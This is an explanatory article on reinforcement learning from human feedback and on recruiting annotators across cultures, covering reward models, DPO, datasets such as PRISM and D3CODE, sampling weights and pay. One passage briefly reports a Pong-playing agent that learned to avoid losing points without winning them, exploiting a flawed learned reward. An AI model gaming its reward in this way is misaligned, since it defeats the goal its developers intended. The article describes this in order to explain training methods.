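# Collecting human feedback from diverse populations and cultures to train AI agents

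## How AI agents learn from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. The system, or agent, may be a chatbot that chooses words or a controller that steers a robot. People called annotators judge what the agent does, and training then makes the behaviour they liked more likely. Some annotators work for data companies, and others are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up. So far, most of these judgments have come from a small number of people in a few countries and languages, while the agents trained on them serve users almost everywhere.

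In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a reward, a number that a programmer has to define in advance. This works for a game with a score, but badly for anything people judge by eye or ear. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a small drone to fly vertical loops. The person who had written their formula for a good loop then compared 1,000 pairs of simulated flights by eye and, excluding ties, agreed with the formula 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An agent that learned from the choices alone still flew the loop on a real drone.

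*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) practical. In its best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human choices between short video clips. The judging took less than an hour, while the agent built up about 70 hours of experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe for chatbots to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022 and describes RLHF today as one of several training stages. Other stages teach a model to follow instructions or to solve problems with checkable answers. RLHF mostly shapes style and manner, on which people from different places are likely to disagree.

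### Forms of feedback

Lambert contrasts two replies to a chatbot user who says they are panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise their slides and stop overthinking it. The other begins with sympathy, then suggests a single run-through and some rest. An annotator can react to these replies in several ways, each of which gives the agent different information.

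The most common form of feedback is a preference comparison, in which an annotator judges which response is better. The comparison records which response the annotator prefers, but not why, and usually not by how much. Its great advantage is that annotators don't need to be able to do the task themselves, whether that is writing replies or flying drones. Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Some interfaces ask how much better the preferred response is, on a five- or eight-point scale, though Lambert notes that developers often reduce the answer to a binary choice before training. Each choice provides little information, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model can attribute a preference to the wrong feature as a result. For example,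 if the sympathetic replies in a dataset also tend to be longer, the choices alone don't show whether annotators preferred the sympathy or the length.

A rating scores one response by itself, with one to five stars or a thumb up or down. It shows how good the response is in absolute terms, provided the annotator uses the scale consistently. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the scale has no fixed reference point, so consistency depends entirely on the annotator. Two annotators who like the blunt reply equally may give it a three and a four.

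An annotator gives a correction by changing what the agent did, such as by adding a kind first sentence to a blunt reply or pushing a robot arm back on course. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, a 2025 paper, defines a correction as a change that makes the behaviour better than it was, so a correction amounts to a comparison that also shows where the fault is. The variation among repeated corrections is informative too. *BEE* (2026), a system for training robots on human interventions, keeps the robot's behaviour close to the human's where corrections agree and gives it more freedom where they vary. This is sensible if corrections vary because the detail is unimportant, but if they come from people who want different things, the variation may reflect disagreement.

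In a demonstration, the annotator shows the agent how to do the whole task, for example by writing an ideal reply or flying an aircraft through a loop by remote control. Demonstrations give the agent a lot of information, but they require someone who can perform the task. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, someone who drives impatiently may want a self-driving car to be cautious.

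*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons rule out more candidate rewards than either corrections or demonstrations, because an annotator can compare any two behaviours, while a correction or demonstration only gives information about behaviours with the same starting point. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It also considers all the feedback an annotator could in principle give, so it does not show which form is most useful per minute of an annotator's time.

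Free comments, written or spoken, are the most flexible form of feedback. An annotator can say that the sympathetic reply is better but that its advice to rest is useless the night before a talk. A comparison would record only the preference. But training procedures need numbers or labels, so the comments must be converted first. Kaufmann and colleagues describe systems that extract approval or disapproval from the text, and others in which a language model reads the comment and rewrites the reward as program code.

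### Training on comparisons, step by step

Training begins with sampling, in which the developer has the agent produce two or more responses to the same prompt. For a robot, the developer uses a pair of clips of its behavior, which were one or two seconds long in the 2017 experiments. The responses should come from the current agent or a closely related model, because models write differently and judgments of one model's writing apply imperfectly to another's.

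Christiano and colleagues let annotators pick either clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them. They counted an "equal" as half a vote for each clip and dropped the pairs that annotators could not compare.

The choices go into a reward model, a second model that learns to give any response a score. For chatbots this is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

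P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that an annotator who sees responses A and B picks A. r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of the two responses, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probability depends only on the gap r_A − r_B, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2.2 gives 90%, and a gap of −2.2 gives 10%. Chess ratings similarly relate a difference in points to a chance of winning.

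Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. For each comparison, the computer calculates −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice, and adjusts the model to reduce the average of these values. A choice with a predicted probability of 90% contributes about 0.1, while one with a predicted probability of 10% contributes about 2.3, so confident mistakes affect the scores most.

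The last step is to train the agent itself. It answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the scores are only estimates, developers add a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the starting model. It also helps to repeat the whole process with new responses and judgments. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered every comparison at the start, in tests with simulated annotators, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies.

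Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. For any reward and any β, an equation gives the best possible agent exactly, and it can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the agent's own probabilities. The score of a response is then β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability in the starting model. Substituting this expression for r_A and r_B in the Bradley-Terry formula gives a rule for training the chatbot directly. Lambert credits DPO with making this kind of training much cheaper to try. DPO makes the same assumption about people as the earlier method.

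### One reward for two groups

The formula assumes that each response has one score. It allows for mixed answers but treats them as noise around a shared opinion. It has no term for two people who consistently want different things.

Of the two replies to the panicking presenter, A is sympathetic and B is blunt. Suppose Group 1 makes up 80% of the population and prefers A 90% of the time, while Group 2 makes up the other 20% and prefers B 90% of the time. The developer collects 1,000 comparisons from the groups in proportion to their size and does not record anyone's group.

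| | Comparisons | Chose A | Chose B | Share who chose the model's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 800 | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| Group 2 | 200 | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 740 | 260 | 74% |

The pooled share for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The reward gap that reproduces this share is the logarithm of 0.74/0.26, or about 1.05. Fitting the groups separately would give gaps of about +2.2 and −2.2, so the pooled gap describes neither group accurately.

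Yet the model appears accurate, since it predicts that 74% of people will choose A and 74% do. The option it scores higher matches 74% of individual choices. This would alarm few developers, because fairly low agreement among annotators is normal in such data, according to Lambert, who notes that it may mask differences between users. Identical people who each chose A 74 times in 100 would have produced the same totals, so more data of the same kind would not show whether people differ.

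Training the agent then makes the problem worse. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give either reply. With β at 1, the best agent under the fitted reward gives A 74% of the time, which at least matches the split. With β at 0.1, a looser penalty, the odds in favour of A rise to about 35,000 to 1, so the agent almost never gives the reply that one in five people strongly and consistently prefer.

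*PAFO* (2026), a paper on fairness in reward models, observes that a model fitted to mixed data tends to learn the majority's preferences, and *MiCRo* (2025) describes a single reward as systematically underfitting a varied population. With more than two options, the pooled winner may not even be the majority's favourite. *AllotNet* (2026), which models moral judgments about humanitarian aid, cites a 2023 result that the fitted scores amount to a Borda count when preferences depend on something the model cannot observe. A Borda count is an election rule that gives an option a point for every rival ranked below it. It can rank first an option that harms a minority, and pooling judgments from many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds. DPO does not solve this problem because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it, the method replaces the reward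 model, but "not with a theory of whose preferences count".

Some training methods preserve disagreement in human feedback instead of averaging it. These methods require knowing or inferring who belongs to which group, which is hard for a global population.

### Population, culture and nationality

A population is everyone whose judgments an agent should reflect, such as all users of a chatbot or all residents whom a public service covers. The annotators should be a sample from it. Culture means the norms, beliefs, habits and ways of speaking that people learn from those around them and largely share with them. A person usually has several cultures, such as those of their region, religion, profession and generation.

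Researchers often record nationality instead of culture, because it takes one easy question with a short list of answers. Nationality is only a rough proxy, since Switzerland has four national languages, Hausa speakers live on both sides of the border between Nigeria and Niger, and migrants may not share the culture of the country whose passport they hold.

Using nationality as a shortcut for culture can hide disagreement, as the two-group example shows. If the 1,000 annotators come equally from two countries, each with the same 80–20 mix, 74% prefer A in both, and an analyst would report that the countries agree. If group 2 instead makes up 5% of one country and 35% of the other, the shares become 86% and 62%. The analyst would then see a mild difference between two countries that both like sympathy, and would miss that a fifth of the people want the opposite. Nationality is still worth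 recording because it is easy to collect and picks up some of the difference, but researchers can't treat a national average as the opinion of a culture.

### What limits scale

The first of three difficulties in collecting judgments from more kinds of people is reaching them. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models, and developers buy it through vendors that are short of suitable workers and favour large customers. A small contract costs around $500,000, and the data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. A vendor's workforce is also a narrow population. Collecting clicks inside a product is cheaper, but it reaches only those existing users who choose to click.

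The second cost is paying annotators for their time. In 2017, comparing two clips took three to five seconds on average. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours, which comes to $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each. By 2026, Lambert put the cost of one human preference on a chatbot's output at $1 or more, and sometimes over $10, partly because annotators have far more to read and judge. Covering minorities multiplies the cost, because a developer who samples the population at random has to buy 5,000 judgments to get 1,000 from group 2.

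A label from an AI model costs less than a cent, which is an obvious reason to replace human labelers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. However, human data has little bias only as a measure of what the people who were asked prefer. In the example above, the pooled human data is a badly biased guide to group 2. A quick click also may not express a real preference, whichever group the person belongs to.

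The third cost is processing what people say. A click needs almost no processing, which is much of the reason comparisons became the most common form of feedback. Comments need a human or machine reader to decide what each one means and which ones belong together, and a worldwide study needs this done in dozens of languages. Language models have made this step far cheaper. The risk is that a remark only a few people made, such as group 2's reason for wanting a blunt answer, is lost before it reaches the agent.

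## Recruiting people across countries, languages and social groups

Before recruiting annotators, a developer has to decide what the sample is for. To learn what a country's adults as a whole think of a chatbot's replies, the developer needs a proportional sample, in which a group making up 5% of adults supplies about 5% of respondents. To make an agent useful in many cultures, the developer needs a decent number of people from each culture, even the small ones. A sample of 1,000 people in proportion to the world's population would include about 180 from India and, on average, less than one from New Zealand. To measure one small group precisely, the developer has to recruit far more of its members than a proportional sample would contain.

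With a fixed budget, measuring a minority's preferences more precisely can make the sample less representative of the country. In a proportional sample of 1,000, a 5% minority has 50 members. If half of them prefer the blunter of two replies, the true share in the whole minority could easily be 14 percentage points higher or lower. Recruiting 400 members narrows this to about 5 points, but if the total stays at 1,000, the minority makes up 40% of the sample and the unweighted average no longer represents the country. The best way to divide the budget depends on how much each group costs to reach and how much its members disagree.

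### Where annotators come from

Academic researchers often recruit through crowdwork platforms, online marketplaces where registered people choose small paid tasks. This is quick and fairly cheap, but the people on these platforms are unevenly spread across countries. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that the platform Prolific had 111,572 fluent English speakers in late 2023, 68% of them in the US or the UK. The team wanted people who still lived in their country of birth, which left 6,584 candidates in Africa, all in South Africa, and 32 in Asia outside Israel. Researchers can now recruit in other languages too. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people ask whether they are talking to an AI, recruited about 750 Prolific participants in 49 countries who mainly used English, Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish or French, and paid them £12 an hour.

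Commercial survey panels, made up of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, cover some countries where crowdwork platforms have few workers. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used one to survey 1,100 people in ten countries, including Egypt, Indonesia and Nigeria. The researchers discarded another 481 participants, mostly for failing an attention check, and dropped China from the plan because the AI model in the study was blocked there.

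People on both platforms and commercial panels have volunteered for surveys, and all of them are online. Probability sampling avoids relying on volunteers by choosing people at random from a list of nearly everyone. For its US panel, Pew Research Center mails invitations to random addresses from a postal file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Many people still decline. Pew reports that when it recruited by telephone, only half of the 19,718 adults it invited agreed to join, even though they had all just completed a long phone survey. In some countries, Gallup also sends interviewers to randomly chosen households, which reaches people without internet access. This is expensive, and it suits a questionnaire better than a chatbot comparison, for which the interviewer would have to bring a device or read long replies aloud.

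Data-labelling firms recruit, train and manage annotators on a developer's behalf. They can find people with rare skills, such as software engineers who read Korean, but hiring them requires the large contracts that Lambert describes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used two such firms to find annotators with relevant degrees, work experience or language skills. These requirements make sense for judging code, but they exclude most of the people who will use a chatbot.

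A product's users are the cheapest people to ask, and they already use the agent for something they care about. Anthropic recruited this way when it used an AI interviewer to interview roughly 81,000 users of its Claude chatbot. This method misses people who tried the product and left.

Community organisations, such as farmers' cooperatives, churches or disability groups, can reach people who would ignore an online advertisement and who trust a local contact more than a foreign company. The cost per participant is mostly staff time and doesn't fall much as the study grows. These organisations tend to reach their own members and their members' friends, so the developer may hear mostly from the best-connected people in a community. The large datasets below come from platforms, panels and vendors instead.

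### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues wanted to find out how much it matters who gives the feedback, so they linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. In November and December 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. Most then talked to chatbots, producing 8,011 conversations with 21 language models.

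The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something people in their community disagree on. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued talking to the highest-rated model. The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. Afterwards, participants rated particular qualities of the replies and wrote a comment, which averaged 29 words. The whole task took about 70 minutes. Participants earned roughly £14,850 in total, or about £1.85 per conversation.

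The sample served two of the aims above. For representation, Prolific supplied 386 people in the US and about 340 in the UK, roughly matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. For coverage, the team ran separate studies in other countries and capped their size so that countries with many active workers would not dominate. The US sample had too many white people, and the UK sample had too few people over 65. The team could match the census more closely only by leaving people out, which cut the samples to 230 in the US and 243 in the UK. An exact match is impossible at this size because the census proportions can work out to a fraction of a person, such as 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24.

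Participants were also unevenly spread across the 75 countries. The sample included 64 people born in New Zealand but only nine born in India and four born in China, and none of those 13 still lived in either country. Only 31 participants were Muslim. About 99% of the text was in English, because Kirk and colleagues wrote the instructions in English and required participants to be fluent in it. PRISM is therefore good evidence of how English-speaking internet users differ from one another, but it provides only weak evidence about other people.

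People in that population agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. When asked whether a model should reflect their own values, they gave an average score of 54, and their answers varied widely.

Group membership had a modest effect on what people chose to discuss. Older participants raised elections and travel more often than younger ones, and US participants asked about abortion more often than those from any other region. But only 11% of the tested links between an identity and a topic were statistically significant. People from different backgrounds often asked nearly the same question, which let the researchers compare ratings of the same exchange. For instance, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People still disagreed about the answers in such cases,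 so differences in topic do not fully explain the differences in ratings.

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others, to see whether these disagreements affect which model comes out best. Among participants from Asia, one of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower than it did overall, and among those from Africa, a Mistral model ranked seven places higher. Some of this is probably chance, because PRISM has only 60 participants born in Asia, and even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. The subject of the conversation also affected the rankings. Zephyr, a small open model, did very well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones.

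The last experiment is the most relevant to training. The researchers simulated a small group choosing its favourite model for everyone, then estimated other participants' satisfaction from their existing ratings. Groups of ten chose worse than groups of 100. In the US sample, a group of 100 men generally chose a model that suited the whole population less well than one chosen by a mixed group of 100. When 100 white people chose, average satisfaction across the population was slightly higher than when a representative group chose, but non-white participants were less satisfied. No choice suited most people. Even the most popular model in the US was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it was shown, alongside at most three others.

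### More annotators and more languages

HelpSteer3-Preference is closer to the data developers use for training. It contains 40,476 comparisons, about a fifth of them in languages other than English, from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Reward models trained on it beat the best earlier ones by about ten percentage points on two standard tests, which mainly measure whether a model can recognise correct, well-made answers.

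The dataset includes annotators from many countries but removes much of the disagreement between them. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments that agreed most, and discarded the pair if even those three were far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something. This rule is reasonable for a coding question, but it would delete a consistent minority view about the sympathetic and blunt replies to the panicking presenter. If four annotators preferred sympathy and one preferred bluntness, the cleaned record would contain three votes for sympathy.

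Wang and colleagues took their multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that early ChatGPT users chose to share, and roughly kept its mix of languages. As a result, 30% of the multilingual part of their dataset is Chinese, eight of the 13 languages are European, and there is no Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. Annotators also had to justify each choice in English, so someone who speaks only Korean could not have taken part.

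Differences between labelling firms can look like differences between countries. Scale AI's annotators, who worked on general, science and coding tasks, mostly called one response clearly better. Translated's annotators, who worked on multilingual tasks, more often chose "slightly better". An analyst who saw only the languages might conclude that speakers of other languages are more cautious. Wang and colleagues suggest that the firms may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. Analysts can't separate these explanations using this data, because each firm worked on different tasks. A developer could avoid the problem by having both firms annotate some of the same items. Community Alignment, another multilingual preference dataset, changes both who the annotators are and what they see.

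### Ratings of safety and offence

Developers also ask people whether a response is harmful, and two datasets from Google researchers measure how much the answer depends on who is asked. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains far more ratings per conversation than usual, so that disagreement is visible. In one part, 173 people in India and the US rated 990 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Between 60 and 70 people rated each conversation. In the other part, 123 people in the US, recruited in similar numbers across age and ethnic groups, each rated the same 350 conversations in English. The researchers later removed 19 of these people for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label.

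The majority of raters disagreed with the company's own safety expert on 34% of the 350 conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the expert had called the conversation unsafe and the majority had called it safe. Ordinary people may be more relaxed than the expert, but a majority vote also hides disagreement, because a conversation counts as safe even if 45% of raters see a danger. With several dozen raters, a developer can look at who those 45% are, which is impossible with the usual three to five.

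*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions, through a survey panel, to rate how offensive they found social media comments. Each comment received at least three ratings from every region. All the comments were in English, so everyone had to read English well.

The regions disagreed most about comments mentioning a religious group, sexual orientation or gender. For example, most people in the Arab, Latin American, North American and Oceanian samples found a remark blaming feminism for transgender athletes offensive, while most in the Indian, Chinese, sub-Saharan African and Western European samples did not. Hiring all annotators in one region would therefore produce a different filter from hiring them all in another.

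Region is a poor predictor of an individual's answers. Davani and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among people in the same region, and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people in different regions. The sub-Saharan African sample was the most distinctive, with agreement of 0.14 among its members and 0.10 with people from other regions, while the Chinese cultural region showed no difference. The researchers also grouped people by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. One of these groups was more cohesive than any region, but members of another agreed more with outsiders than with each other.

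### Global Dialogues

People can also say directly what they want from AI instead of rating responses. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, surveys about 1,000 people around the world every two months. It recruits them through Prolific and hosts discussions on Remesh, a platform where participants answer in their own words and react to what others wrote. According to Prolific's *Case Studies*, Prolific divides each round's sample by region and population size, and in regions where it has many participants it also balances the sample by sex and country.

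The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Of the respondents, 58% said they trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. About 55% trusted chatbots, but only 34% trusted the companies that make them. Two-thirds reported using AI for emotional support at least monthly, which would be surprising in a random sample of the world's adults, so these figures are best read as the views of frequent internet users.

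Agnew, CIP's research director, explains that CIP also uses the answers to test models, treating the answers as the correct description of what the public thinks. For open questions, that description is partly an estimate. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes how Remesh uses machine learning models to predict how much each participant would agree with every answer. This makes it possible to compare thousands of answers without anyone reading them all, but the predictions are probably least reliable for participants unlike most of the others.

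### Weighting and effective sample size

When a sample has the wrong proportions, researchers usually correct for it by giving people different weights. A person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose half of a country lives in cities and half in the countryside, but an online study of 1,000 people reaches 900 city dwellers and 100 rural people. Each city dweller then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each rural person gets 0.5/0.1, or 5.

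The weighted average is balanced, but it depends heavily on a few people. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of the loss, the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

This is the number of people in an evenly weighted sample that would give about the same precision.

| | Respondents | Weight of each | Sum of w | Sum of w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 900 | 0.56 | 500 | 278 |
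| Countryside | 100 | 5 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1,000 | 2,778 |

The effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778, or 360. If opinion is evenly split, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 5. The developer could have had the same precision with 640 fewer interviews by recruiting 180 city dwellers and 180 rural people. This balanced sample is also cheaper if recruiting a rural person costs less than nine times as much as recruiting a city dweller.

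Well-run surveys lose much less precision. In Canada, Pew Research Center (2025) interviewed 1,024 people and reported a design effect (the actual sample size divided by the effective one) of 1.36, so the survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 750 people.

Kish's formula applies to the overall average and assumes that opinions vary about equally in both halves. Whatever weights the developer uses, an estimate for the countryside alone is still based on 100 people and has a margin of error of about 10 points. Having the same people rate more conversations doesn't make up for having too few people in a group. The 350 conversations in DICES have 36,400 usable ratings, but only 13 of the raters were multiracial.

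Weighting also can't replace people who weren't recruited. India has nearly 18% of the world's population, so each of PRISM's nine Indian-born participants would have to count as about 30 people to match that share. Their answers would represent well over a billion people, though none of the nine lived in India.

During training, the developer multiplies each person's contribution to the reward model's error (the −log P of the Bradley-Terry formula) by that person's weight. This can keep the city dwellers from having more influence than everyone else just because there are more of them, but the model still learns only one score for each response.

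### Translation, pay and consent

Most of these studies avoided translation by recruiting English speakers. Davani and colleagues chose English partly because annotators around the world often label English text anyway. But in many countries, people who read English well are likely to be richer and better educated than their neighbours. English comments also contain few of the insults and political quarrels that matter outside the English-speaking world. The team let participants say that they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese cultural region. It seems unlikely that Americans understood the comments least, so they may have been more willing to say when they did not understand.

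A fully translated task needs a translated consent form, instructions, scale labels and help messages, along with responses that sound natural in the language. Survey researchers usually have native speakers test all of this before launch. Translation can be done on a large scale, as in UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, which covered 21 countries in 36 languages. Software can still limit which languages a study uses. *RealityTest* picked French over Arabic, which has about as many speakers, because speech models handled French better.

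Pay differs greatly between studies. Kirk and colleagues offered everyone £9 an hour, while Davani and colleagues paid above the market rate in each country and followed local minimum-wage rules. In *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity* (2024), participants received about $8 or ¥800 an hour, though ¥800 was worth little more than $5 when the paper appeared. A single worldwide rate treats the same work equally, but it is worth far more in some places than in others, so it attracts different kinds of people. A local rate avoids this problem and costs less, but developers then pay people less because they live in a poor country. Researchers should report what they paid, because a difference between two countries' answers may partly reflect who found the pay worthwhile.

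PRISM's consent form said that a model might write something biased or harmful, that the researchers would publish participants' conversations without names, and that participants had 14 days to withdraw their data. It also said that anyone who stopped partway through a stage would not be paid for it. This rule pressures someone upset by a conversation to continue, particularly if they need the money. The task did not work on mobile phones, which excluded people whose only computer is a phone.

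Removing names gives participants limited protection when their profiles still include their age, religion, country and views on abortion. The risk is greatest for members of small groups, whom the study most needs. Davani and colleagues set no quota for non-binary people because recording their identity would be unsafe in many countries, and they did not ask about sexual orientation. Kirk and colleagues add that annotators rarely share in the profits from their work and have no control over whether developers act on their feedback.

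### Quotas

A quota sets how many people a study must recruit from a group. The main argument for quotas is that samples recruited without them can be skewed towards a few groups. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), an English-language online survey about AI, set no geographical limits and received answers mainly from Millennials in Europe. Of the members of the public who responded, 30% worked in technology. Even with quotas, studies recruit few of the people who are hardest to reach. D3CODE aimed for at least 15% of participants in each region to be 50 or older, but in sub-Saharan Africa only 53 of 530 (10%) were.

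One objection to quotas is that they treat people as spokespersons for their groups. For example, a developer might recruit ten Nigerian women, average their answers and call the result what Nigerian women think. Davani and colleagues warn that efforts to diversify annotators often reduce their differences to demographic ones. Their results support the warning, since people from the same region agreed only a little more with each other than with people from elsewhere. PRISM also supports it, since most identities had no clear link to most topics.

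Disagreement within groups is a strong objection to predicting a person's answer from their group, but a much weaker one to using quotas for recruitment. If people within a group disagree, a study needs more of them, and a quota can help ensure it recruits them. PRISM's experiment with groups of 100 men and 100 white people shows that leaving people out can make them worse off even when group membership predicts individual ratings poorly. After filling quotas, a developer can keep each person's answers separate, report the spread within each group, and check whether some other division, such as moral values, explains more of the disagreement.

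Researchers pick categories they can use everywhere, such as age and gender, and so can miss social divisions that matter only in some countries. Davani and colleagues, for example, left out caste, although it matters a great deal in India. Broad labels can also hide who is in the sample. PRISM's "Middle East" group is 94% Israeli, so a developer who used it to fill a regional quota would hear from almost no one in the Arab world, Turkey or Iran.

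## Choosing the responses that people compare

Recruiting people from many cultures helps only if the responses they compare differ in ways they care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on the user's faith, and others want a secular reply about healing taking time. If the developer samples four candidate responses and all four are secular, religious annotators will pick the warmest or the shortest. The data will then show which secular reply they liked best, but not that they wanted a religious one.

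If no comparison sets a religious reply against a secular one, the reward model has to extrapolate a religious reply's score from the reply's other features. A larger or better-balanced sample of people doesn't fix this.

If the chatbot writes a religious reply 4% of the time, most sets of four responses will not include one. The chance that at least one of four independent responses is religious is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. To raise that chance to 60%, the developer would have to show each annotator 23 responses.

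### What people chose and what models wrote

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared people's choices with models' default replies. They described both using two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, national pride and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which put reason and individual choice ahead of custom. The second runs from survival values, which centre on economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, environmental protection and a say in public decisions.

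The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or for help with public speaking. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts, with four responses to each. Two responses expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, and a third was balanced between them. The fourth was the default reply of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. About 70% of the prompts tested one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

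Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, the balanced response 0.5, and the response at the opposite end 0. People's average scores across prompts spread widely around the middle in all five countries. The countries looked much alike, even though Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate countries well in the original survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because people disagree about God or abortion in a way they don't about travel tips. Some of the spread within countries is probably due to chance, since each person's score on a dimension comes from about seven choices at most.

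The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, judged whether each answer was more secular-rational or more self-expressive than the balanced response. Its judgments matched the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' answers were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. In Hindi, some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values.

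Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English responses align with only 41% of human preferences. They calculated this by taking the lowest score any model received on each of the two dimensions and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than every model.

The 59% figure leaves out every choice of the default Llama reply, so it doesn't mean that 59% of people dislike what models write. Participants picked the default 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude these choices, because the default was usually secular-rational or self-expressive and gave that side two of the four options. But the exclusion also discards evidence that ordinary replies suit many people.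 With the default included, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, though a sizeable minority in every country stayed on the survival side.

Annotators usually see at most four responses at once, so the results for sets of four matter more for collecting feedback. Zhang and colleagues report that 60% to 80% of these sets contained no traditional response or no survival-oriented one. Averaged across models, 85% of sets lacked a traditional response, slightly above that range, and 70% lacked a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably make the responses express more values.

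### Similarity between models

Different models' default responses resemble each other, so taking candidates from several models, as PRISM did with 21, may add less variety than expected. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of more than 70 models. Software converted each response into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content, and each pair of lists was scored for similarity, with 1 as the maximum. Among the 25 models examined most closely, responses from two different models to the same prompt had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82.

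In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Even when two responses expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief, their similarity was typically about 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the original study had no human answers for comparison. But they still found a lot of repetition when they counted ideas. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses mentioned a river.

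*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw et al., 2026) compared responses from 23 open models in 13 languages with volunteers' answers to the same prompts. Average similarity was 0.657 between two people's answers, 0.750 between two models' responses and 0.857 between two responses from the same model. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque. The study had only about three human answers per prompt, so it may miss some of the variety among people. The results suggest that using more than one model adds some variety, but less than there is among people.

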